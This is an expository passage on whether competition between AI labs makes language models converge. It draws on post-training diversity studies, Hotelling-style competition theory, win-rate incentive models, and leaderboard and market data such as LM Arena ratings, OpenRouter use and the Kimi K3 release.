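Fortier and colleagues began with two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training: instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. They gave each copy the same 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, collected 50 answers to each request, and measured the average embedding similarity between a model's own answers.

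| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues read this as strong convergence after the first stage, with modest increases later. That reading fits OLMo better than Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found a baseline similarity of about 0.71 for different ideas. Compared with that baseline, the smaller Tülu model showed almost no clear convergence after instruction tuning, and most of the rise came with preference training. The table leaves out the base models because they can't produce comparable answers without special prompts.

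To find out what instruction tuning adds, Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they later tested. The tuned model still used some metaphors more often than others, such as time as a river and doubt as a shadow. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When they added the metaphor the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When they added the sixth most common one, its share reached only 1% to 12%. Adding a single metaphor about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

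But five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, less than 1% of the examples, were enough to teach it, so "does not introduce" is too strong. A lab that rewards a particular kind of answer even occasionally could probably create a new tendency to give it.

Finally, they tested three base models directly, asking each for 100 metaphors per topic. With a bare prompt the answers were varied. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", clear favourites appeared:

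| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The study's only evidence of similarity between developers is that the three models had the same favourite metaphor on two of five topics, and a related one for hope. The amount "already present" also depends heavily on the prompt. In one test, the river's share of time metaphors was 82% when the prompt included familiar metaphors and 27% when it included less conventional ones. The favourites also changed with the small tuning run, after which Llama preferred a map to a bridge for language, a photograph to a time machine for nostalgia, and a compass to a light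 for hope.

Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared several versions of OLMo 3 7B with their common base model on 15 tasks. Two versions that had gone through all three stages of post-training kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average but were much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% and 80% for the full versions. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, compared with 38% on one coding test.

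The two studies are compatible. A base model can have latent favourites and still give varied answers until post-training narrows the range. But a model that repeats itself need not resemble its rivals. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river half the time and to a thief half the time. Their answers match half the time. If post-training makes both always choose the river, they always match, but if it makes one always choose the river and the other the thief, they never do. Even if pretraining supplies the likely answers, that doesn't establish whether competition leads labs to favour the same one.

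A base model also reflects its developer's choices about which websites to keep, which texts to license and how much code or synthetic text to add. The developer may choose the mixture that scores best on benchmarks. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more assistant-like text in pretraining. So if base models are similar, the similarity arose before post-training, but competition may still have contributed to it. The models tested were also small and open, and outsiders can't run the same test on the base versions of GPT or Claude.

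### The comparison that would isolate competition

The cleanest experiment would post-train one base model twice, using the same methods and amount of training. One version would be trained to win votes or climb a public ranking, and the other to meet a standard that doesn't depend on rivals, such as the needs of one hospital. Researchers would then compare each version's mistakes with those of other labs' models. Suppose that, on questions both models got wrong, the ranked version gave the same wrong answer as its rivals 55% of the time and the other version did so 50% of the time. The ranking would then account for 5 percentage points of the similarity, and the remaining 50 would be the baseline. The experiment would need several repeats, since two identical training runs can also produce somewhat different models, and it would not measure any influence of competition on the base model.

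None of the studies discussed here directly compares models from developers under more and less competitive pressure. The closest is Parikh's one-word census, in which models from major US labs gave more conventional answers (an average of 1.54 bits) than models that hobbyists and small developers had tuned for a distinct persona (2.50 bits). Major labs presumably face more pressure from rankings, but their models also differ in size, base model and amount of post-training. Most of the gap arose because the persona-tuned models sampled more widely, and their single most likely answers were closer to those of other models. Seven models for business customers, whose makers may care less about public rankings, averaged 1.56 bits, almost the same as the major US labs' models.

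Parikh also tracked three open post-training pipelines stage by stage and found that instruction tuning moved models furthest towards the common answers, while later stages changed little. If that holds at frontier labs, competition would have to make models similar largely through the labs' choice of example answers, rather than through preference votes alone.

Karouzos and colleagues have already done part of the experiment. Among the OLMo versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. The reward alone can therefore change how varied a model is. Outside researchers could next train OLMo 3 twice, once on published votes from a preference arena and once on ratings from a single group of specialists.

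## Why being compared with rivals rewards matching them

The second of the five claims is that a lab gains more by matching its rivals than by differing from them. Economists have debated this claim about shops since Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) modeled two sellers of the same product on a street with customers spread evenly along it.

The argument is simplest if both shops charge the same fixed price, so every customer goes to the nearer one. Suppose the street is 100 metres long, with shop A at the 20-metre mark and shop B at 70. The halfway point between them is 45, so B serves the 55% of customers who live beyond it. If B moves to 21, the halfway point shifts to 20.5 and B serves 79.5%. A can then jump over B to 22 and serve 78.5%. The shops leapfrog towards the middle, and once both are at 50, neither can gain by moving. Customers would be better off with the shops at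 25 and 75, where nobody walks more than 25 metres, than with both in the middle, where some people walk 50.

Hotelling's own version lets the sellers choose their prices too. Let L be the length of the street, c the cost of carrying the goods one unit of distance, and a and b the distances from shops A and B to their own ends of the street. B's profit is then

(c/2) · (L + (b − a)/3)²

This grows with b, so B again moves away from its own end and towards A. Hotelling meant the street to stand for any quality on which products differ, such as the sourness of cider, and concluded that "buyers are confronted everywhere with an excessive sameness." He applied the argument to political parties too. A party that moves towards the centre wins some voters there and keeps its most committed supporters, because they like the other party even less.

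### How prices can drive sellers apart

Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that Hotelling's formula holds only while the shops are far enough apart. Suppose the street has length 1, the carrying cost is 1 per unit of distance, and each shop is 0.4 from its own end, so that they are 0.2 apart. Under the formula, both charge 1, and each serves half the street and earns 0.5. But if A cuts its price to just under 0.8, even customers next to B save money by going to A. A then serves everyone and earns almost 0.8. B would then cut its own price, and there is no pair of prices at which both would stop. When the shops are equally far from the ends, stable prices exist only if each is in the outer quarter of the street, so the formula can't show that they end up in the middle.

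d'Aspremont and colleagues then changed one assumption and let the carrying cost grow with the square of the distance. Stable prices now exist wherever the shops are, and each seller does best by moving as far from the other as possible. If both start at the quarter points, each charges 0.50 and earns 0.25. If A retreats to the end of the street, its share of customers falls from 50% to 46%, but it can charge 0.69 and earns 0.32. Moving closer to a rival wins customers, but it also forces both sellers to lower their prices, and here the second effect is larger.

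Firms also cluster under other assumptions. De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*, proved that any number of firms will gather at the centre, at prices above cost, if customers' tastes vary enough. When people choose partly for personal reasons, a small price cut no longer takes all of a neighbour's customers, so being close is less dangerous. Irmen and Thisse, in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, showed that when products have many characteristics and one matters much more to buyers than the rest, firms differ as much as they can on that one and match each other on all the others.

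Voters in a preference arena pay nothing, so the version without prices fits arenas well. The version with prices fits the sale of access to models, since a customer who regards two models as interchangeable will probably buy the cheaper one. A lab that cares about both its ranking and its profit is under pressure both to match its rivals and to differ from them, and we can't tell from the theory alone which pressure is stronger. The result with many characteristics may be the most realistic, because models differ in many ways. It suggests that labs could look distinctive in one respect, such as coding, and be much alike in others.

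Hotelling also assumed that everyone buys the same amount, however poorly the product suits them. If customers it suits poorly buy less, sellers have less reason to move towards the middle, though Hotelling still expected them to stay closer together than is best for the public.

A bigger difficulty is that positions on Hotelling's street represent differences in taste, such as how sour people like their cider. The street might describe how cautious or talkative a model is, but nearly everyone wants code that works. To explain capability profiles, we need a theory in which more of any capability is always better and a lab has to decide where to spend its effort.

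### Dividing a fixed budget of quality

Donahue and Raghavan (2026) offer such a theory in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*. Their market has several tasks, such as coding and translation. Each model's value on a task measures how good its answers are. A lab that enters the market can divide a fixed total value, V, among the tasks however it likes.

For each task, users choose one of the available models. They usually choose the best one but sometimes make mistakes, especially when models are close in value. The chance that they choose a model with value v is

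P = exp(v/β) / Σ exp(vⱼ/β)

The sum covers every model available for the task, and β is the amount of noise in users' choices. As β approaches zero, users always pick the best model, and when β is very large, they pick almost at random. The lab tries to maximise its average win rate, which here is P averaged over the tasks.

In Donahue and Raghavan's example, a single rival model has a value of 5 on each of two tasks, and the noise is 1. A new lab has a budget of either 12 or 8. The last column below shows the total value users get across both tasks, with each model's value weighted by how often users choose it. Without the new model, they would get 10.

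| New model's values | Average win rate | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 (budget 12) | 0.73 | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 (budget 12) | 0.50 | 17.0 |
| 4 and 4 (budget 8) | 0.27 | 9.5 |
| 8 and 0 (budget 8) | 0.48 | 12.8 |

With a budget of 12, the even split wins much more often but gives users much less. The win rate doesn't reflect this difference because it can't exceed 100%. Moving 6 points from the second task to the first raises the win rate on the first from 73% to nearly 100% but lowers it on the second from 73% to under 1%. Users who need the first task get an answer worth 12 instead of 6, but the lab gets very little credit for that.

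With a budget of 8, both the lab and users do better if the lab concentrates its spending. An even split would make the new model second best at everything and leave users slightly worse off than if it didn't exist, because some would choose it by mistake.

The crossover is at a budget of 10, the rival's own total. With that budget, a lead on one task means an equal deficit on the other, so the two win rates add up to 1 and every split does equally well. In this small market, a lab with a larger budget than its rival does better by spreading its effort, and a lab with a smaller one does better by concentrating it.

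### Why the best reply is a copy

An even split is best in the example only because the rival is equally good at both tasks. Against a single rival worth r on a task, the chance of winning depends only on the lead, v − r:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − r)/β))

If the lab's win rate is the same on every task, its lead must also be the same on every task. Its values are therefore the rival's values plus a constant:

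v = r + k, where k = (V − R)/T

R is the rival's total and T is the number of tasks.

A lab has reason to equalise its win rates because extra value raises the win rate most where the contest is close. A small improvement raises the win rate by p(1 − p)/β per point, where p is the current win rate. This effect is largest when p is one half and shrinks as the lead grows. A lab that is well ahead in coding but only level in writing can gain by moving some effort from coding to writing until its leads are equal. A lab that is behind on both tasks has the opposite incentive, because each gain brings it closer to an even contest and makes the next gain larger.

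Suppose the rival is worth 8 in coding and 2 in writing, and the new lab has 12 points to divide between the two tasks. Its best choice is 9 and 3, which wins 73% of comparisons with the rival on both tasks. An even split of 6 and 6 would win only 55% on average. Users would benefit most from a model worth 0 in coding and 12 in writing, because it would be strong where the rival is weak. They would get a total value of 20.0, compared with 11.5 if the lab built the 9-and-3 model, but the writing model would win only half of its comparisons. Raman and colleagues apply a measure to real ratings that removes each developer's overall strength. By that measure, the 9-and-3 model has exactly the same capability profile as its rival.

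"Copying" describes this less accurately when a lab has several rivals. If one rival's model is worth 8 on one task and 2 on another, and a second rival's is worth 2 and 8, a new lab with a budget of 18 to split between the tasks does best with 9 on each. It then at least matches the strongest rival on each task without resembling either one, so a market of specialists can reward a generalist.

Donahue and Raghavan prove a general version for any number of tasks and rivals. The new lab must equalise its win rates to do as well as possible whenever

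V ≥ 2 · T · β · max log(Σ exp(vⱼ/β))

The sum again covers the existing models on one task, and the maximum is the value for the task with the strongest competition. With a single rival, β times the logarithm equals the rival's value, so the threshold in the first example is 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. A separate exact result for two tasks confirms that the true crossover in that example is 10. The general threshold is a safe upper limit on the crossover, so equalising may be best well below it.

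With many tasks, however, a small overall lead isn't enough to make matching the rival on everything the best strategy. Suppose there are ten tasks, the rival is worth 5 on each, and the new lab has a budget of 55. Spreading it evenly gives a lead of 0.5 on every task and a win rate of 62%. Abandoning two tasks and putting about 6.9 on each of the other eight raises the win rate to 69%. With a budget of 65, the even spread is best again. Frontier labs often have narrow leads, but in this model a lab with a comfortable lead has the clearest reason to match its rivals on everything.

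Labs also adjust existing models. Donahue and Raghavan analyse two labs that each make one small improvement. If one lab's win rate on a task is p, the other's is 1 − p, and each point of improvement raises either lab's win rate by p(1 − p)/β, where β is the noise. Both labs therefore always choose the task where their win rates are closest. Suppose users choose A and B equally often for coding but choose A 90% of the time for writing. With β = 1, a point of improvement raises either lab's win rate by 0.25 in coding and 0.09 in writing, so both work on coding.

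Users would gain more if A improved its writing, which they already rely on, and B improved its coding. They would lose a little if B's writing got slightly better, because more of them would choose B for writing even though A would still be better at it.

But choosing the same task to improve doesn't make two models more alike. If both labs add one point in coding, A is still as far ahead in writing as before. This part of the theory predicts that labs will share priorities, but their models' capabilities can remain different.

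### Counting value as well as wins

Donahue and Raghavan propose a different score, *weighted win rate*, which multiplies the chance that users choose a model by the value it delivers:

weighted win rate = P × v

In the first example, splitting the budget of 12 evenly scores 0.73 × 6 on each task, or 8.8 in total. The concentrated model scores almost 12 on the first task and nothing on the second, so the lab now does better by concentrating. If there is no ceiling on quality, a new lab always maximizes this score by putting its whole budget into the task with the weakest competition. Whenever the budget is above the general threshold, users are also better off than under ordinary win rate.

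Donahue and Raghavan compare weighted win rate to revenue, which is market share multiplied by price. The same trade-off appears in the correction of Hotelling, where the shop that moved to the end of the street served fewer people but earned more from each. A lab scored by weighted win rate can likewise lose some comparisons and still score well if it delivers much more value in the others.

The score also has weaknesses. It requires someone to measure value, but leaderboards use win rates partly because people are poor at giving absolute ratings. It also treats a worthless answer the same as no answer, though a worthless one may mislead users who choose it by mistake. When labs make small improvements, the score can produce worse results than ordinary win rate, but only if one model is so far behind that improving it on either task makes users worse off.

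The contrast looks much smaller on benchmark data. Donahue and Raghavan applied their formulas to MT-Bench-101, which scores models out of 10 on each of 13 conversational tasks. They imagined a new model with 120 points to distribute across the tasks, competing with the three weakest models in their data. Under ordinary win rate, the best distribution gave it scores from about 6 to 10. Under weighted win rate, the best distribution gave it 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the last. Even though they chose the 120-point budget to bring out the difference between the two incentives, the specialized model is still excellent at almost everything. The calculation also uses real models' scores only to describe the existing market, and doesn't test how any lab responds to a ranking.

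### How well the theory fits real labs

The copying result assumes that rivals don't change how they divide their budgets. If they can, the labs may never settle on a stable split. Suppose the new lab has a budget of 12 and chooses 6 and 6, and the old lab can redistribute its 10 points. The old lab is now behind, so it should put all 10 on one task, which raises its average win rate from 27% to 49%. The new lab's best reply is to copy again, with 11 and 1. The old lab then does best to move all 10 points to the other task, and the cycle continues, with the stronger lab copying the weaker one and the weaker one moving away.

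This resembles a more general result. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) found that current benchmarks create contests with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever developers choose, at least one would gain by changing its choice alone. Raman and colleagues do find an equilibrium, but they assume that returns on investment diminish strongly enough. The endless chase is also unrealistic, because real labs can't rebuild their models after every move by a rival. Still, it shows that the best response at one moment may not reliably predict where a market ends up.

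The result for weaker labs also depends on how users choose. In an older contest called Lottery Blotto, a competitor's chance of winning a task is its own value divided by the competitors' combined value on that task. Under this rule, the weaker lab, with a budget of 8, would win 44% of the time by splitting its effort evenly but only 31% by concentrating it. Donahue and Raghavan note that when tasks are equally valuable, the only equilibrium in Lottery Blotto is for both competitors to spread their effort evenly. They prefer their own rule because people are more likely to confuse options that are close in value.

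The fixed budget is a more doubtful assumption. In the model, a point spent on coding does nothing for writing, but better reasoning or more computing power may improve both. That would fit the general dimension that Epoch AI found in benchmark scores. Suppose a third of the effort a lab puts into either task benefits the other task instead. A lab that puts all 12 points into the first task then gets a model with 8 points in that task and 4 in the other. Users get 12.6 from this specialist and 11.5 from the even split, a difference of 1.1, compared with 5.5 without the carry-over. Carry-over makes models more alike whether or not anyone compares them, and it reduces what users lose when labs imitate one another.

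Raman and colleagues give a numerical example, with carry-over included, in which two developers turn investment into capabilities in very different ways. One invests only in the first of two inputs and the other only in the second. Their capability profiles are still almost identical, because both investments mainly improve the capability that carries 65% of the weight in the ranking. Labs can therefore use different research methods and still produce similar models if they compete on the same ranking.

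Most importantly for systemic risk, this argument concerns how good a model is at each task, not which mistakes it makes. Win rate gives a lab no direct reason to share its rivals' errors or to avoid them. In the earlier example of two models tied at 80 out of 100, exactly one model was right on 32 questions with independent errors and on 16 with correlated ones. Each model wins half of those questions, and if a coin toss decides the rest, both have a win rate of 50% in either case. A leader that cared only about staying first might prefer shared errors, because its rival would then have fewer questions on which to beat it, but the labs Donahue and Raghavan describe care about their average. Labs working on the same tasks could still end up with similar errors if they used the same training data.

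Benchmark scores also leave out style and usability. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores differed only slightly. According to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, people told the models apart by using them and noticing differences in usability, fit with a product and behaviour over long tasks. Labs might match one another on everything a benchmark measures and still compete by differing in these ways.

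The evidence on whether labs match their rivals is mixed. Raman and colleagues looked at 12 developers on LM Arena and compared each one's gap to its best rival in a category with its improvement at the next release. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. This is roughly what we would expect if labs were evening out their leads and deficits. But the developers' profiles were, on average, almost exactly as similar as random shuffling would produce, so matching had not given them all a common profile. The catching up was also linked mainly to a developer's own weaknesses, and less to unusually strong rivals. A lab deliberately matching its competitors should also respond to their strengths, so the pattern may only mean that a lab's weakest areas are the easiest to improve.

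## When competition rewards difference

A lab scored by win rate often does best by matching its rivals. But competition can reward difference when users compete with one another, when users want different things, or when labs differ in what they can build cheaply. Researchers have modelled all three cases, but most of the evidence on how real labs behave comes from one study of leaderboard data.

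### Users who compete with one another

An advertising slogan is worth less if a competitor has the same one. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models people who use AI tools to produce things like this. (Raghavan later worked on the win-rate argument with Donahue.) Each person produces one output. If C people produce the same output k, each of them receives

d / C^γ

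where d is what output k is worth to someone who is alone in producing it, and γ is how much duplication hurts. When γ is 1, people who duplicate one another share the value equally. When γ is infinite, duplicates are worth nothing.

Suppose two people each need a slogan, γ is 1, and they can use an idea worth 3 or an idea worth 2. If both always used the better idea, each would get 1.5, but either could get 2 by switching. They can't coordinate, so each does best by varying their choice. The table compares three strategies that both might follow.

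| Use of the better idea | Chance of a duplicate | Average value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 1.50 |
| 80% of the time (equilibrium) | 68% | 1.80 |
| 60% of the time (best for both) | 52% | 1.90 |

Competition makes the slogans more varied, but still less varied than would be best for the pair. Someone who switches to the less popular idea also spares the other person a duplicate, but isn't rewarded for that benefit.

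Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally. Outputs become more varied as more people compete or as duplication hurts more, but never more varied than is best for the group. Adding a third person to the example lowers use of the better idea to 68%, but the best rate for the group falls to 55%. At equilibrium, the group still always gets at least half of the greatest possible total value.

Differences between labs' tools matter because each tool restricts what its users can do. In Raghavan's model, a user can make a tool's answers more or less varied but can't change the order in which the tool ranks them. If the second-ranked answer is worthless, a user who wants the third must accept the second at least as often as the third. Another tool with a different ranking can therefore win users even if its first answer is usually worse.

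Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and try not to give the same answer as anyone else. Six small open models played 25 combinations of letter and category. Each simulated player chose how randomly its model should sample answers, and in the main tests players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. Llama 3.1 was the better choice for a player with no competitors, giving a valid answer 92% of the time against 68% for Phi-3.5. But when up to 15 players could choose between those two, most chose Phi in the larger games. With more random sampling, Phi gave a range of valid answers, while much of Llama's extra variety came from wrong answers. In every pairing of the six models, both models kept some users once enough players took part.

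These tests used fixed tools, so Raghavan did not test whether labs would respond by building more distinctive models, though that is a plausible inference. The argument also applies only where duplication makes an answer less valuable. A homework problem is no worse because another school sets the same one, and every patient should get the correct dose of a medicine. Even in Scattergories, a unique wrong answer scored nothing. This kind of competition rewards variety among good answers, so it could make slogans more varied without reducing correlated errors.

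### Users who want different things

A distinctive model can also do better when nobody minds duplicates but people have different tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and two concise models compete with one detailed model. In most preference arenas, people compare two answers at a time, so each concise model would win 55% of its comparisons on average and the detailed model would win 40%. If people chose among all three at once, the concise models would split their supporters and get 30% each, and the detailed model would come first with 40%. Raghavan suggests that an arena with more than two options might rank distinctive models higher for this reason. Customers can usually choose among many products, so a distinctive model may do well in the market even if an arena ranks it last.

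In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) work out when differences in users' tastes are enough to keep products different. In their market, companies that run AI products each choose one model from a shared pool, as a design app might. Users go to the product that suits them best. A company's payoff is its share of users, weighted by how well its model scores with them.

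The paper compares two markets, each with two companies, two available models and two equally large groups of users:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First market, model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| First market, model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Second market, model 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Second market, model 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |

In the first market, the companies choose different models. The company with model 1 attracts all of group A and earns 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. If it switched to model 2, the two companies would share all the users and it would earn only 0.41. In the second market, model 1 is worse for everyone, so both companies choose model 2. The average scores are the same in both markets, so ranking the models by average score can't predict which outcome to expect.

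The first result holds only for a narrow range of group sizes, however. With the same scores, the companies choose different models only when group A makes up between about 46% and 58% of users. If it makes up 60%, both choose model 1, even though model 2 has a much higher average score (0.83 against 0.68). They do so because each company earns 0.34 from splitting all the users, compared with 0.32 from serving group B alone. Group B then has to use a model that scores 0.35 for it, although one that scores 0.80 is available.

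Wei and colleagues prove a general version. One model can take the whole market whenever the largest group's share of users is at least

1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

Here ρ is the model's smallest lead over any alternative in the largest group, and Γ is the largest gap in either direction in any other group. If ρ and Γ are equal, a group with two-thirds of the users is enough. The formula is conservative. In the example, it gives a threshold of 95%, but the true threshold is 58%.

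Adding models doesn't necessarily help. In another of the paper's examples, the average score users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84 when both companies adopt a new model. In a simulation with image generators, adding one that specialised in new subjects spread users more evenly across companies, but adding a second strong generator of cats and dogs spread them less evenly.

Companies in this market converge by using the same supplier. Xu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Heterogeneous Data Game*, instead study labs that each train their own model. The labs' customers have different data, as hospitals with different patients do, and each customer prefers the model with the smallest errors on its own data. The outcome depends on how reliably customers identify that model.

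If customers choose precisely, each picks the model that is best for it, so a compromise model may win nobody. When there are enough labs for the market to settle, most of them specialise. If customers choose noisily, any small improvement wins a few more of them. Each lab then does best by minimising its average error across all customers, so every lab builds the same model. With only two labs and noisy choice, identical models are the only stable outcome.

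In between, the same market can settle either way. Xu and colleagues give an example with eight labs and two groups of customers, which make up 53% and 47% of the market. In one equilibrium, all eight labs give the larger group a weight of 0.53 in training. In the other, four labs give it about 0.76 and four about 0.30. In either case, no lab would gain by changing its model, so how similar the models are could depend on where the labs started.

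Labs that specialise also favour the largest customer groups. In an example with ten labs and four customer groups that make up 60%, 35%, 3% and 2% of the market, six labs build for the first group, four for the second and none for the other two.

### Labs with different strengths

Even if all users wanted the same things, labs might differ in what they can build cheaply. For example, a lab whose customers include many programmers may learn more from each dollar it spends on coding. Raman and colleagues include such differences in their contest, where each lab's payoff is its win rate minus the cost of its investment.

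Labs can specialise when their advantages differ enough, and the paper's simplest example illustrates how much is enough. It has two equally weighted categories, such as coding and writing. A lab's capability in a category is its productivity there multiplied by log(1 + effort). One lab is four times as productive in coding as in writing, and the other is the reverse. Each unit of effort costs the equivalent of 5.6 percentage points of average win rate. In equilibrium, each lab puts one unit into its stronger category and nothing into its weaker one, so it wins 67% of comparisons in the stronger category and 33% in the weaker. At the margin, further effort in the stronger category would raise its average win rate by 5.6 points per unit, which equals the cost, while effort in the weaker category would raise it by only 2.8 points, which is less than the cost.

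The next table varies how productive each lab is in its weaker category and keeps the rest of the example fixed. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two labs' profiles. It is 1 when the labs have the same relative strengths and 0 when they have no strengths in common.

| Productivity in weaker category, relative to stronger | Capability in stronger category | Capability in weaker category | Similarity between labs |
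|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

A 10% disadvantage barely changes the profiles, while a 50% disadvantage separates them completely. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that if two labs' production differs by at most a small amount ε, their similarity falls short of 1 by at most a multiple of ε². They also prove that if the labs' costs of further improvement always differ by at least δ, their capabilities differ by at least a multiple of δ. Both theorems assume that small changes don't upset the equilibrium, and the second also assumes that the cost differences last however much the labs improve.

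Nobody outside the labs knows how productive each one is in each category, so we can't use the theorems to determine which row of the table is most realistic. Labs that buy the same data and hire the same people are presumably closer to the top rows.

### What the leaderboard data show

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in LM Arena ratings, using data on 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used the eight categories available throughout: coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, conversations with several turns, and English.

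The clearest trend is a narrowing of the gaps in performance. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leading model's margin fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th, and 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, a gap at which the leader wins about 64% of votes, rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Some of this narrowing would happen without any catching up, because the 10th-best of many models is usually closer to the top than the 10th-best of a few.

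The evidence on capability profiles is much harder to interpret. Raman and colleagues subtract overall strength and category averages, which removes any profile that all labs share. Suppose two labs are both rated 100 points higher in coding than in writing. Their profiles are identical, but nothing remains after the subtraction. If the gap is instead 102 points for one lab and 98 for the other, the first is left with +1 in coding and −1 in writing, and the second with the reverse. These remainders are exact opposites, just as they would be if they were 50 points instead of 1.

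The average angle between labs is therefore uninformative. In each category, the remainders must add up to zero across labs, so some labs have to point away from others. If n labs have remainders of about the same size, the average cosine between them has to be about

−1 / (n − 1)

which is −0.053 for 20 labs. Raman and colleagues found an average of −0.048, against −0.051 after random shuffling. The close match between these figures is mostly arithmetic and is very weak evidence against a common profile.

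The size of the remainders is more informative, because it measures how far labs depart from the shared pattern. It rose at first and has recently fallen, both for the 14 developers present in every quarter and for the full set. We would expect the recent fall if labs had been matching one another's strengths. But ratings also become more precise as votes accumulate, and less noise would shrink the remainders. Raman and colleagues correct for noise when they study catching up, and the same correction would help here.

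Some differences between labs last. Of the 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 never changed sign over the 11 quarters. If each sign were an independent coin toss in each quarter, we would expect about 0.1. The quarters aren't independent, since a lab's best model may stay the same for several of them, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cohere, for example, was consistently stronger than expected in creative writing, and Anthropic was consistently weaker than expected in English. Some labs also had similar strengths. IBM and Microsoft were relatively strong in maths, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in instruction following and longer queries.

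The catching up described earlier, where a gap 10 points larger predicts 4.8 points more improvement, was estimated from 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. The estimate was 4.6 points for releases in 2025 and 8.5 for those in 2026. However, the method compares each gap with that developer's usual gap in the category. If some releases happen to be worse at coding than others, a more typical release will usually follow an unusually weak one, and the gap will shrink whether or not the lab was responding to rivals. Raman and colleagues show that noise in the votes is too small to explain the result, but real variation between releases still could. The estimate is also compatible with lasting specialities, because a lab can return to its usual strengths each time. Raman and colleagues do not claim that evaluation caused any of these patterns.

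Customers have also spread out across developers and models. Raman and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many labs' models through one account. They calculated an effective number of developers, which is 5 if five developers have equal shares of use and lower if their shares are unequal. This number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, and the equivalent for models grew 2.4-fold. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data exclude large companies' negotiated contracts and the labs' own consumer products.

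When use is spread more widely across suppliers, customers depend less on any one of them, but this isn't evidence that the models differ. Five identical models at the same price would probably split the market too.

### How labs set their products apart

Price is the easiest difference to document. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would be an open model, free for anyone to download. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares K3 with other models available at the time. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

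| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index's tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 cost half as much as Sol per output token but only 29% less to run on the tests, because its outputs were longer. It was also the slowest of the five. These labs were selling quite different combinations of quality, price, speed and openness.

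The market reaction suggests that investors expected the closest substitutes to suffer most. Shares in Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model, fell 35% around K3's release, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese lab with an open model, fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have other large businesses, lost about 1%. The version of Hotelling's theory with prices would predict this pattern, since a rival that moves close to a seller forces its price down. But chip shares were falling and companies were reporting earnings in the same days, and Taboga does not attribute the falls to the release alone.

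Customers don't all move to the cheapest adequate model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people use it. It attributes this to differences customers care about, such as speed and output quality. Taboga lists other reasons to stay with an expensive supplier, including bundled products, the trouble of switching and trust in its contracts. These would protect a lab's prices even if its model behaved exactly like a cheaper one.

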